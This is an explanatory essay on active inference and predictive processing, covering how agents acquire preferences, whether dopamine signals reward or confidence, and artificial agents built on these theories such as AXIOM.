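Klein builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). Two women can read and believe the same report about the water, yet one pours her glass away while the other, a chemist, fills a bottle to take to her laboratory. If Lewis is right, an agent with a complete and accurate picture of the world could not work out from that picture alone which conditions to attach to its predictions. It would also need some record of what it cares about.

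Lewis also tried to prove that a rational person's desire for something cannot be her degree of belief that it is good. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that opponents of Hume can avoid this conclusion by adopting a version of causal decision theory, or by arguing that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) finds that the proof relies on a condition inconsistent with the decision theory it assumes. Klein's challenge doesn't depend on the proof, since predictive theorists equate wanting coffee with expecting it, not with believing it is good.

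The water example is less of a problem for an agent that plans. Contamination changes what drinking leads to, which even a Humean could treat as a change of belief. Suppose a planner's preferences are 0.9 for being refreshed, 0.08 for staying thirsty and 0.02 for being ill. While it trusts the tap, tap water and bottled water each have a risk of about 0.11. If it then learns that tap water causes illness nine times in ten, the risk of drinking it rises to 3.21, compared with 2.53 for staying thirsty. The agent switches to bottled water without changing its preferences. A drought cannot weaken those preferences either, because nothing updates them.

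The dilemma is harder to avoid when a want changes but beliefs about its consequences do not. For example, someone can tire of a dish that tastes the same as ever, and a planner with fixed preferences cannot represent this change.

### Learning preferences by counting

The main attempt to explain such changes by Bayesian updating comes from *Active Inference*, the comparison with reinforcement learning by Noor Sajid, Philip Ball, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston. Their agent starts out uncertain about its own preferences and learns them from what it observes. In its simplest form, the rule is

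$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \alpha\,o_i, \qquad C(i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}$$

where *c_i* is a count for outcome *i*, *o_i* is 1 if the agent has just observed that outcome and 0 if not, and *α* is a learning rate. Every count starts at 1, so the agent has no favourites at first. The more often it meets an outcome, the more it prefers it.

The researchers tested the agent on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a frisbee. The lake had nine squares. One held the frisbee and another had a hole, and the agent could not leave either of these squares once it arrived. When the researchers set the preferences by hand, favouring the frisbee over the hole by about 3,000 to 1, the agent averaged 99.9 points out of 100. An agent with no preferences and no means of learning any averaged about 50, because it sought only information and could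 learn where the frisbee was equally well by finding it or by falling into the hole.

Some of the agents that learned their preferences came across the hole first, kept observing themselves in it, and came to prefer holes. Others came to prefer frisbees in the same way. The agent keeps a separate tally for each time step. For example, its counts for hole, frisbee and plain ice at the fourth step might each start at 1, with each observation adding 1. If it is in the hole at that step in five successive episodes, the counts become 6, 1 and 1, and its preference for the hole at that step is 75 per cent. When the agent had to learn about the lake as well as its own preferences, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

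Sajid and her co-authors do not regard this as a failure, because they think the agent has learned what sort of creature it is. They count it as successful if it can maintain a consistent pattern of behaviour, whatever the game's designer intended. They accept that such unintended preferences would be unwelcome in an agent built for a particular task. But their definition also counts being stuck as success. The simulated hole does the agent no harm, so the agent can stay there and persist. An animal that came to prefer a pit because it had fallen into one would probably starve, and the definition does not account for that difference.

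Another problem with the rule is that an agent that is often thirsty learns to prefer thirst. If its counts are 90 for being refreshed and 10 for being thirsty, 100 more observations of thirst halve its preference for being refreshed, from 0.9 to 0.45. Similarly, if contaminated water kept making an agent ill, the agent would gradually come to prefer illness.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of counting to larger environments in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, using a method they call Pepper. They trained a neural network to model each environment and then froze it, so any later change in behaviour had to come from the agent's preferences. The agent went through 50 episodes and updated its preferences after each one. One version counted kinds of tile, and another counted states in the network's internal representation of the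 environment.

When the map of a 256-square lake never changed, agents that counted states settled in a small patch. They roamed most widely when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring and headed for one of two favourite places, depending on where they started. Agents that counted tiles mostly came to prefer neutral ones, which covered most of the lake. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and some that started beside a wall stayed there.

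The dark-room problem therefore returns in a new form. In the earlier calculation, an agent without preferences had a 25 per cent chance of staying in the dark. If the agent starts with a count of 1 for each of its four possible observations and then observes darkness ten times, that chance rises to 79 per cent.

Sajid and colleagues also tried discarding agents' old preferences after five episodes. These agents explored more consistently, and their favourite state could change even on an unchanging lake. Forgetting lets an agent revise its preferences, as Klein's dilemma requires, but only in favour of whatever it has met recently. The researchers advise against using Pepper where people need to control an agent's behaviour, as with self-driving cars.

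### Liking and frequency

Junker and colleagues object to the counting rule by imagining such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It doesn't understand the menu, so it orders a different dish each night until it knows what each dish is and how it tastes. Then it starts to learn its preferences by ordering at random and keeping a tally. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which adds to the tally. Eventually it concludes that it enjoys spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life.

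The mathematics supports the complaint that such a preference is arbitrary. Suppose the agent chooses between spaghetti and one other dish, each with a starting count of 1, and always gets the dish it orders. The softmax rule then makes it order each dish with a probability equal to its preference for that dish. This process is a Pólya urn, so before the first order, the long-run share of spaghetti is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Whichever dish the agent happens to order first has a 75 per cent chance of becoming the one it orders more often, regardless of how either dish tastes.

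People sometimes come to like things as they get used to them, as may happen with coffee. But Junker and colleagues point out that one bite can be enough to tell good food from bad, and that some preferences, such as the aversion to pain, may be innate. People also tire of food they eat every day, whereas the counting rule would make them like it more.

They also argue that an agent's beliefs and preferences will converge if the same observations update both in the same way. The spaghetti eater both likes and expects spaghetti every evening, and it is hard to see how it could come to like one thing and expect another. A defender could reply that the two can differ for a while. Someone who moves from Naples to Oslo may still prefer spaghetti after she has learned to expect fish. Under the counting rule, however, enough fish dinners would change her preference whether or not she enjoyed them,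 and a commuter whose train was usually late would eventually want it to be late.

An agent could avoid this by basing its preferences on different evidence, such as how good an outcome was for the agent rather than how often it occurred. That would resolve Klein's dilemma, because a drought would no longer teach the agent to prefer thirst, while one bad glass of water could teach it to avoid the tap. But the agent would then need some way to determine which outcomes were good.

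### Where a signal of value could come from

Natural selection is one possible source of an agent's preferences, since it may have shaped creatures to predict food, water and what *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* calls "general flourishing". An agent with fixed preferences can still change its behaviour a great deal by learning what leads to what, as the planner with the contaminated tap did.

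Some 2026 planning models work in a similar way, except that researchers set the goals instead of evolution. Waldeck's agents and the schema agents of Van de Maele and colleagues learn how their worlds work while pursuing goals chosen in advance. Neither model resolves the dilemma, because neither is meant to explain how an agent could acquire a new ultimate goal.

If preferences are fixed, every new want has to be a means to an old one, which leaves out people like the mathematician who no longer works on proofs for anyone's approval. A fixed preference for "general flourishing" could explain her work, but it is vague enough to explain almost anything. Fixed preferences would also mean that reducing prediction error explains how people pursue their ultimate aims but not how they come to have them.

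The body is a more flexible source of values. Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish epistemic learning, about what is true, from value learning, about what is good or worth doing, and they describe predictive processing as an attempt to combine the two. In their account, the body works like a barometer, registering how an encounter affects its upkeep. A woman who vomits after drinking from the tap can learn that the water is bad for her without keeping a tally of outcomes.

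This explains how a single experience can change a preference, at least when the experience affects the body. The account has more trouble with other wants. To cover them, Kiverstein and colleagues extend first priors to habits and skills. But if a habit counts as a first prior only because a person keeps returning to it, the account comes close to the counting rule that produced the hole-seeking agent. They can appeal to feeling to distinguish welcome habits from unwelcome ones, but that again raises the question of whether feeling already contains desire.

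Reinforcement learning supplies the signal directly, as a reward. Da Costa and colleagues describe a common way to reproduce this in active inference, which is to fix the agent's preferences over observations and let it learn which states produce the observations it prefers. The agent learns this by counting how often each state and observation occur together. Da Costa and colleagues compare the method to Q-learning, in which an agent learns a value for each action in each state from the rewards and punishments that follow. The method fails if the agent misjudges which state it is in, as when a diner blames the fish for an illness that the water caused and then avoids the fish instead of the water.

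The counts in this method can change freely because they record what the world is like. They don't alter the preference for the rewarding observations, so the agent can learn that a tap has become dangerous while still wanting to be well. If the reward for spaghetti also fell with each plate, the agent could tire of spaghetti while still expecting it on the menu. That would meet both of Klein's requirements, but the reward would be a signal of value separate from the agent's predictions. According to Junker and colleagues, the only obstacle to adding such a signal to predictive processing is the ambition to explain the whole mind through prior beliefs and Bayesian updating.

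## Evidence from brains and behaviour

Dopamine is the best-known candidate for a separate signal of value in the brain. Many neuroscientists think it carries information about reward. If so, brains have the kind of signal that strict predictive processing tries to do without. Defenders of active inference think dopamine signals confidence instead.

### Dopamine as error or as confidence

The standard account, from reinforcement learning, is that short bursts and dips in dopamine encode reward prediction errors. Suppose an animal has learned that a light is followed by a drop of juice half the time, and we give the juice a value of 1. When the light comes on, the animal expects 0.5, so the error is +0.5 if the juice arrives and −0.5 if it doesn't. The animal then uses the error to update what it expects next time.

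On the active-inference account, dopamine signals the precision of the agent's beliefs about its policies, or how confident it is that its plan will lead to what it prefers. This precision, *γ*, multiplies the policies' scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A confident agent therefore nearly always follows its best plan, while an unconfident one chooses more randomly. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, tested a version in which

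$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \bar{Q}}$$

Here *α* reflects how confident the agent generally is, and $\bar{Q}$ is the average value of its plans, defined as the negative of their risk. $\bar{Q}$ is zero when the plans would match the agent's preferences perfectly and negative otherwise. If *α* is 18, near the participants' average, precision is 6 when $\bar{Q}$ is −2, 12 when it is −0.5, and 18 when it is zero. Good luck raises precision and setbacks lower it, so the two accounts predict bursts and dips at many of the same moments.

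Schwartenbeck and colleagues scanned 26 people playing a waiting game like the one Pezzulo and colleagues later simulated, and analysed data from 24 of them. Each game began with an offer of between 9 and 35 pence. Over four or eight trials, the player could accept it or hold out for 80 pence and risk getting nothing. The players had practised for an hour beforehand, so they had little left to learn about the odds. Activity in the two midbrain areas that contain most of the brain's dopamine neurons followed the model's trial-by-trial estimate of precision. When the researchers added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, precision still had a reliable effect in one area and narrowly missed significance in the other. Neither of the added variables had a reliable effect.

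This is the most direct support for the confidence account, but it has gaps. Brain scans of this kind don't measure dopamine itself. The researchers found an effect of the level of precision but no reliable effect of changes in it, although the theory links bursts of dopamine to changes. They also didn't test reward prediction errors, because they considered these part of learning. But the standard account also predicts a response when an offer jumps to 80 pence, since that is better than the player expected, however well she knows the odds.

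In *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (2020), Adams, Moutoussis and colleagues injected 25 people with a tracer that binds to one family of dopamine receptors. The number of receptors available in part of the striatum, an area that receives dopamine from the midbrain, was related to how variable people's choices were in a separate learning task. Receptor availability was related both to *α*, the active-inference measure of general confidence (p = 0.029), and to the parameter that represents random choice in a reinforcement learning model (p = 0.020). The relationship was strongest for a measure that combined the two theories' parameters (p = 0.0006). A drug experiment supports this link. In *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs* (2023), men who took a drug that blocks these receptors varied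 their investments more in a task about trusting others.

These results suggest that dopamine affects how consistently people choose, as the confidence account predicts. In influential reinforcement learning theories, dopamine had other roles: driving learning and setting how vigorously an animal acts. But reinforcement learning models already include a parameter for how random choices are, so a theorist can link dopamine to that parameter without adopting active inference.

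A 2025 experiment with mice shows that the brain can combine inference with reward. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options whose payoffs switched unpredictably, while a fluorescent sensor measured dopamine release. Models in which the mice used Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the task's hidden state best explained their choices, and matched the dopamine measurements better than models without such beliefs. The researchers were testing the idea that dopamine signals reward prediction errors computed from these beliefs. A mouse that learns this way infers what the world is like and separately registers how much reward it gets, which is closer to the Humean picture than to the strict predictive one.

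In their 2026 review, Friston and Parr accept that the two accounts make the same predictions up to a point, and suggest two places to look for a difference. One is the response to information that brings no reward. If dopamine signals confidence in a plan, a cue that only narrows down what to do should trigger it, and they cite research in which such cues did. A reward learner might also respond to some of these cues. An unexpected hint about which of two levers will deliver a reward raises an animal's expected reward from 0.5 to 1, which is a positive reward prediction error.

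Another example is Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons die and movement becomes slow and sparse. Medication that restores dopamine improves movement before the patient has had time to learn, so an error signal that only drives learning cannot explain this. However, in theories that link background dopamine to vigour, its level reflects the average rate of reward, and raising it should make patients move more readily straight away. The example therefore counts against the idea that dopamine only drives learning, which few reinforcement learning theorists now need to defend.

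A link between dopamine and uncertainty would not settle the question either. Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, describe reward-learning circuits that store the average reward in the difference between two sets of connections and the spread of rewards in their sum. The background level of dopamine in these circuits controls the animal's willingness to take risks. The direction of the effect is also unclear. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) cites recordings from primates in which sustained dopamine activity signalled expected uncertainty. This looks like the reverse of confidence, although uncertainty about a reward is not the same as uncertainty about a plan.

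### Variety, value and choice

Researchers can also compare the theories by looking at choices. An agent that minimises risk should prefer variety even when it brings no extra reward. The simulated coffee drinker showed this preference when it tended to prefer a cupboard that might be empty.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, looked for such a preference in 20 students who had not eaten for several hours. Each student made 300 choices between two lotteries. A lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely, and at the end the student received a snack from one of the lotteries she had chosen. The snacks were the six she had ranked in the middle of a list of 18, which excluded any she strongly liked or disliked.

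A lottery with one snack has an entropy of zero, and one with four has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. If a student likes all the snacks equally, a value maximiser has no reason to prefer either lottery, but a risk minimiser should choose the one with more snacks. Of the 20 students, 16 leaned towards higher entropy after the analysis allowed for how much they liked each snack. In trials where the fitted active-inference model clearly favoured one option and the value model did not, students chose that option 75 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted both models to these same choices, so this figure does not show how well either model would predict new choices.

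The published scores for individual students are more mixed than the averages suggest. The active-inference model did better for 15 students and the value model for five, but a single student accounts for about two thirds of the total difference. The researchers compared the models using a method designed to withstand such outliers, and it still favoured active inference. But when they gave everyone the same fixed precision, the two models' total scores were almost identical. Three students reliably preferred less variety. This is hard to explain if people minimise risk, because the entropy term always counts in a lottery's favour.

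The students may simply have liked fuller pictures, since more snacks on the screen meant higher entropy. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 19 people and coloured squares instead of food, participants again preferred the option with more colours. This rules out appetite but not a liking for fuller displays. A better test would show two snacks in both lotteries and change only the odds. The pictures would then be the same, but the entropy would be 0.69 at odds of 50:50 and 0.33 at 90:10.

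Other researchers have used surprise in theories of reward. In *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Sumiya and Katahira (2020) propose a model in which surprise lowers an outcome's value to the person who receives it. People should then avoid options that often surprise them, which is nearly the opposite of seeking variety. In *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (2024), an agent learns values from reward but uses surprise to work out which of its decisions produced which result.

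Adams and colleagues compared active inference with eight reinforcement learning models, using the choices of 75 people. Participants saw one of four abstract images and had to learn by trial and error whether to press a button. They could win 10 pence with two of the images and lose 10 pence with the other two. The correct response brought the better result 80 per cent of the time. Active inference came fifth overall, but it did best for the 26 people who ended up above chance with every image.

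| Task | Participants | Active inference | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a better offer | 24 | Explained 81% of the variance | Expected utility, 78% |
| Snack lotteries | 20 | Fitted 15 people better | Expected utility, 5 people |
| Learning when to press | 75 | Pseudo-R² of 0.224 | Reinforcement learning, 0.270 |
| Learning when to press, accurate performers only | 26 | Pseudo-R² of 0.334 | Reinforcement learning, 0.326 |

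(A pseudo-R² measures fit on a different scale from the percentage of variance, so only figures within the same row are comparable.)

The result for accurate performers may have little to do with motivation. The active-inference model used the structure of the task, which the instructions had explained, and became more decisive as it gathered evidence. The reinforcement learning models learned values only from experience, and their choices stayed equally random throughout. Active inference also did better for people who settled early on one response, even when that response was wrong. As Adams and colleagues point out, more advanced reinforcement learning agents can also use the structure of a task. Their comparison therefore shows that some people infer what is going on instead of relying on accumulated reward, but not that these people have prior preferences in place of rewards.

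### Apathy and imprecise predictions

If desires are predictions that resist revision, people whose predictions about the outcomes of their actions are too imprecise should be apathetic and appear to accept things as they are.

Hezemans, Wolpe and Rowe (2020), in *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes*, tested this in 47 healthy adults. Participants pressed a sensor to send a ball across a screen, and the force of the press determined where it stopped. They tried to land it on a near or far target, sometimes for money. In 320 of the 1,080 trials, the ball vanished soon after it set off, and they had to say where it would have stopped.

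Participants' answers were heavily biased towards the target. On average, they reported a ball that stopped 100 pixels short as about 30 pixels short. They had reason to expect their shots to land near the target, but their estimates implied that they expected a much narrower spread than their shots actually had. This is good evidence that people hold optimistic predictions about their own actions.

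The link with apathy was weaker. Participants with less precise predictions reported more behavioural apathy, such as trouble getting started on things, on a questionnaire (r = 0.37). This correlation accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation between people. Precision did not correlate reliably with emotional apathy, social apathy or the total score. Hezemans and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether imprecise predictions cause apathy or result from it.

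In the study by Hezemans and colleagues, participants aimed better when money was at stake, but their predictions became slightly less precise relative to their performance. This is awkward for the theory, because if wanting something consists in predicting it precisely, a reward should make the prediction more precise. Hezemans and colleagues suggest that people relaxed their expectations so they could learn more from their mistakes. That is plausible, but it means that someone can try harder while her predictions become more open to correction, so precision measured this way is not a simple gauge of motivation.

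In *Noradrenergic deficits contribute to apathy in Parkinson's disease*, Hezemans, Wolpe and colleagues (2022) used a shorter version of the task with 17 patients and 20 healthy people of similar age. More apathetic participants again gave less weight to their predictions (a standardised effect of −0.35). The patients did the task once after taking a placebo and once after taking atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels. On average, the drug did not affect the weight they gave their predictions. But it tended to raise that weight in patients whose locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, had deteriorated most (r = −0.59 between the condition of the locus coeruleus and the change in weight). The change came mainly from the precision of the predictions rather than the precision of the sensory evidence. The experiment was small and did not test whether the drug made anyone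 less apathetic.

Atomoxetine mainly targets noradrenaline, so this result doesn't support the claim that dopamine signals confidence, though the drug can also raise dopamine in the frontal cortex. Friston and Parr's scheme includes both chemicals, linking noradrenaline to the precision of prior beliefs and dopamine to the selection of actions, but each extra kind of precision makes the theory harder to refute.

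Neither of these studies compared precision with the usual explanation of apathy, which is that apathetic people are less sensitive to reward or more sensitive to effort. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* reviews evidence for that explanation and adds that apathetic people may learn too little from rewards or too much from the effort that actions require. Another experiment fits neither view easily. In *The effect of apathy and compulsivity on planning and stopping* (2022), people could keep searching for a better option or stop. Those with more symptoms of apathy were more likely to continue the longer they had searched, beyond what the likely gains justified. Low confidence in a policy should make choices more random, but these people seemed to persist with what they were already doing.

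### Separate regions for control and value

In their 2018 goal-hierarchy model, Pezzulo and colleagues assign control and motivation to separate streams in the brain. They place control in the upper outer parts of the frontal cortex, with more abstract goals further forward. They place motivation in a chain that starts with areas that regulate the body, such as the hypothalamus and amygdala. The chain continues through the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low and near the midline) to areas further from the midline that help people hold back short-term urges.

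Some evidence suggests that higher levels of the motivational chain influence lower ones. When an animal learns that a signal no longer predicts danger, connections from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex inhibit the amygdala, which suppresses the old fear. In people, activity in one of the outer areas strengthens that area's connection with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

Pezzulo and colleagues designed their model to fit a division between control and value that neuroscientists already accepted, and hierarchical theories of reinforcement learning also fit that division. If the division is real, it gives anatomical support to the Humean reading of the model, in which the motivational stream contains the desires. The model itself claims that this stream sets the precision of goals. Researchers could test this claim by disrupting the middle motivational level in someone on a diet. If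 the claim is right, the diet should then have less influence on what she eats, although she would be no hungrier and would still know how to order an apple.

### Why the same results fit both theories

The neural evidence for predictive processing is much stronger for perception than for motivation. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a 2025 review by several dozen neuroscientists, is limited to the sensory cortex and discusses reward prediction errors in a supplement. Even for the senses, according to the review, researchers are still investigating which cells and layers produce predictions and errors. Its proposed experiments would present animals with sights and sounds that break a pattern, or omit expected ones, and test whether the same circuits respond in each case. The results could show how a mouse registers an unexpected image, but would reveal little about motivation,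 such as why it wants food.

Friston and Parr argue that, because the free energy principle is so general, researchers should focus less on whether a brain does predictive coding than on how it does it and with which generative model. On this view, the experiments above can test specific proposals, such as the formula for *γ*, but not the principle itself.

Even specific proposals are hard to tell apart when modellers derive preferences from rewards, as Da Costa and colleagues did. In the waiting game, Schwartenbeck and colleagues used the same kind of formula, exp(*κR*), with *R* as the money and *κ* as the player's sensitivity to it. The logarithm of a preference is then *κR* plus a constant. If *H* is the entropy of the outcomes a policy would lead to, its weighted value is

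$$\gamma Q = \gamma\,(\kappa E[R] + H) + \text{constant} = \gamma\kappa\left(E[R] + \frac{H}{\kappa}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. Without it, the rule is that of an ordinary reward maximiser who also gets a bonus of 1/*κ* for each unit of entropy. With *γ* at 3 and *κ* at 2, for example, the active-inference agent chooses exactly like a reward maximiser who multiplies values by 6 and treats one unit of entropy as worth half a unit of reward. A person's choices therefore couldn't show which of the two kinds of agent they were.

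In the snack study, Schwartenbeck and colleagues concede that a theory of utility could include a bonus for variety, but argue that active inference requires one, while a utility theorist would be adding it after the fact. This is an advantage for active inference, because requiring the bonus makes the theory easier to refute. But it also makes the three students who preferred less variety a problem for active inference, whereas a utility theorist can give them a negative bonus.

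All the active-inference models in these choice experiments have preferences separate from their forecasts, so their successes support the version of the theory that includes something like desires. Of the studies described here, only those by Hezemans and colleagues are directly relevant to the stricter idea that motivation comes from predictions that resist revision.

An experiment could still distinguish the two accounts of dopamine by making reward and confidence move in opposite directions. Suppose a player slightly prefers a chocolate bar to a biscuit, with preferences of 0.55 and 0.45, and has an even chance of getting either. The screen then shows that she will get the chocolate bar, which she must press a button to claim. This is better than she expected, so the standard account predicts a burst of dopamine. But being certain to get the chocolate bar matches her preferences less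 closely than an even chance of each snack, so the risk rises from 0.005 to 0.598. With *α* at 18, her precision falls from 17.9 to 11.3, so the confidence account, at least in the version Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested, predicts a dip in dopamine.

Researchers could run the experiment on mice with two flavours of food and the kind of sensor used in the 2025 study. A burst would count heavily against this version of the confidence account. A dip would count against the standard account, but not against a version in which the brain adds a bonus for variety to the reward before computing the error. To avoid adjusting that bonus to fit the result, the researchers would have to estimate it from each animal's earlier choices and use it to predict the size of the dip.

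## Artificial agents built on these theories

Experimenters have to infer from choices and brain activity whether an animal's preferences are separate from its predictions, but the builder of an artificial agent has to decide this in advance, because the program must contain the agent's goal in some form or receive it from outside. The builder also has to decide which parts of the generative model to supply and which the agent should learn.

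### An arm that fulfils its own predictions

*Dynamic planning in hierarchical active inference* (Priorelli and Stoianov, 2024) begins with about the simplest agent of this kind, an arm with a single joint. The designer supplies two functions. One predicts what the joint's sensors will register at a given angle, and the other predicts how the angle will change. The goal can be a prior belief about the angle or part of the second function, which then predicts that the arm will move towards the target. Neither version needs a reward or a cost function.

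The agent tracks three errors: the differences between the sensed and predicted signals, between the estimated angle and the prior, and between the estimated and expected velocities. It adjusts its estimates to reduce all three, while the motors reduce only the first. Suppose the prior puts the arm at 90 degrees, the sensors read 0, and both are equally precise. The estimate is then 45 degrees. If the motors move the arm to 45, the estimate rises to 67.5 and the arm follows, so the remaining distance to 90 halves each time. If the prior were four times as precise as the sensors, the distance would shrink by four fifths each time.

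This agent does not integrate across levels or really anticipate over time. It estimates its velocity but does not compare possible futures, so it would push against an obstacle in its path.

Engineers have seldom tested the idea that predicted bodily signals can drive action, although it is central to the theory. Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics*, found that few robot studies examined whether these predictions could replace an inverse model, the component that computes motor commands. Most robot studies focused on learning the generative model, while simulations without robots rarely did. Few studies of either kind examined precision closely.

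### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. The arm's behaviour is "reactive" because the arm fulfils predicted sensations without anticipating the consequences of moving. Behaviour is "sentient" if the agent chooses actions by predicting what it would observe after each one and scoring the results by expected free energy, *G*. The term describes this method of choosing and implies nothing about feelings. Behaviour is "intentional" if the agent also aims at a particular end state. The paper suggests that thermostats are reactive, that insects might be sentient, and that mammals might be intentional.

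They tested the distinction by simulating a 2022 experiment in which neurons grown in a dish controlled the paddle in the video game Pong. Nobody knows what such neurons find rewarding, so the original experimenters sent them unpredictable noise whenever they missed the ball. The simulated player started with no knowledge of how the game worked and no intention to hit the ball, but it learned that misses led to random input. If each of its 30 pixels is equally likely to be on or off after a miss, the ambiguity is 30 × ln 2, or about 20.8, which raises the *G* of any action that leads to a miss. Within about two minutes of simulated play, the player managed rallies of up to seven hits.

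The experimenters gave this agent its goal by following misses with noise. If they had sent the noise after hits instead, the agent would presumably have learned to miss.

The agent did worse on a wider and shallower court, where it had to start moving the paddle earlier, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. Friston and colleagues then specified hitting the ball as the intended state and let the agent plan backwards from it. The agent reached rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after three minutes.

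A backward planner starts from the intended state and finds every state from which one action could reach it. It repeats this for the states it finds until it arrives at the agent's present state. The number of rounds is the length of the shortest route. The planner then adds a penalty, *H*, to the *G* of any policy whose next move leads to a state from which the agent could not reach the goal in the remaining steps, so the agent avoids those states.

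Planning backward from the target saves a great deal of computation. In one simulated maze with 100 locations and five possible actions, the target was 12 steps away. A planner that scored every sequence of 12 actions would have to evaluate 5¹², or about 244 million, sequences. The backward planner needs 12 passes through a table of 10,000 yes-or-no entries that record which locations connect.

The maze also shows how an intention can work alongside preferences. The agent disliked black squares, which Friston and colleagues compare to getting a shock. When it preferred white squares by odds of about 2.7 to 1, it crossed a black square to shorten its route. When the odds were about 55 to 1, the planner ruled out black squares, and the agent took a route of about 20 steps around them to reach the same place.

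They also gave two agents the same 100 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between towers to match a target arrangement. Both agents evaluated only their next move. One had preferences about what it saw, so it favoured arrangements that looked like the target. It failed whenever the solution took five moves or more. The other planned backwards from the target and solved every problem, including some that took eight moves.

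Backward planning requires precise knowledge of the present state and of what each action does. It is also insensitive to risk, because it counts a move as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold. A shortcut that usually fails can therefore look as good as a reliable one, at least until the agent also considers expected free energy (*G*).

Friston and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. This is plausible only for "model-free" methods, which learn the value of actions without predicting their consequences. They acknowledge that model-based reinforcement learning also simulates possible futures, and backward induction is a standard technique in that field. They also say that the intentional Pong player optimises no reward or cost, but their planner assigns a high cost to states off the route.

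### Passing a plan down to the body

To build an agent that can use tools, Priorelli and Stoianov propose hybrid models, which make decisions in discrete steps and carry them out as continuous movements. A planner that moves between squares does not need the continuous part because it does not have to control muscles.

They connect the two through the prior that served as the goal of the single-joint arm. A higher unit, rather than a designer, can set this prior and change it as the task proceeds. Other units form a chain that follows the body's structure, with each limb segment's position depending on the one before it. The agent can represent an object by the postures suited to using it, so a cup might correspond to one grip for drinking and another for throwing. The agent integrates across levels to turn decisions into movements, and anticipates over time to choose between them.

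Matsumoto and Tani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, combine the same two kinds of prediction in a recurrent neural network, whose units carry information from one moment to the next. The higher layers change more slowly than the lower ones. A unit with a time constant of 2 retains half of its state at each step, so only about 0.1 per cent remains after ten steps. With a time constant of 10, about 35 per cent remains after ten steps. The slow layers can therefore represent the overall course of an action while the fast ones represent its details.

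Matsumoto and Tani's network learns from examples of a robot's movements. Given a desired final state, it searches for internal states that would generate a sequence ending there. The sequence includes predicted joint angles, which a conventional controller converts into motor commands. In simulated robot tasks, the network planned better than a forward model, which predicts the results of motor commands. A search through a forward model can settle on combinations of commands that the robot never practised, for which the predictions may be wrong. The network avoids this by penalising plans that depart from the patterns it learned in training.

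The penalty makes the robot more reliable in familiar situations, but it also discourages new behaviour. The score does not include information gain, so it does not reward exploration. In this respect, the score is closer to the free energy of the future than to *G*.

### AXIOM and reinforcement learning

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of the same name and compares it with two reinforcement learning systems on ten simple video games. The agent's goal comes from the points that the games award and deduct. It learns to predict these points and chooses sequences of actions by combining the predicted points with the expected information gain.

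The agent's designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and occasionally affect one another. One part of the model divides the screen into objects, and another sorts them into types. A third describes their movements with a few patterns, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth learns which circumstances change an object's movement or the score. The agent adds components when the existing ones cannot explain its observations, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components that duplicate each other. Merging can let the agent generalise from a few misses to expect a loss of points whenever the ball hits the bottom of the screen.

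Each agent played every game for 10,000 steps, in ten separate runs. BBF is model-free, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the world and trains on its simulations. The table gives the average total score.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
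| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM had the highest average score of the three full systems in six games and tied for the highest in two. It scored lower than the other two in Cross and Drive, although the paper describes its scores as higher or on par in every game. Its largest advantages, in Gold and Hunt, depended on merging components. Without merging, its scores in those games fell to 45 and 48.

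It was also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took about 18 milliseconds per step, and planning took another 252 to 534 milliseconds. In total, it needed less time per step than DreamerV3 but more than BBF, which does not plan.

AXIOM scored higher on average in eight of the ten games when the researchers removed information gain, the term that makes it curious, from *G*. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but in Cross the average rose from −68 to −7. The researchers explain that curiosity led the agent into situations that were informative but lost it points. Curiosity might help over a longer period, but in most of these games AXIOM's success owed more to its model of objects than to information gain, which is what distinguishes *G* from a plain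 measure of reward.

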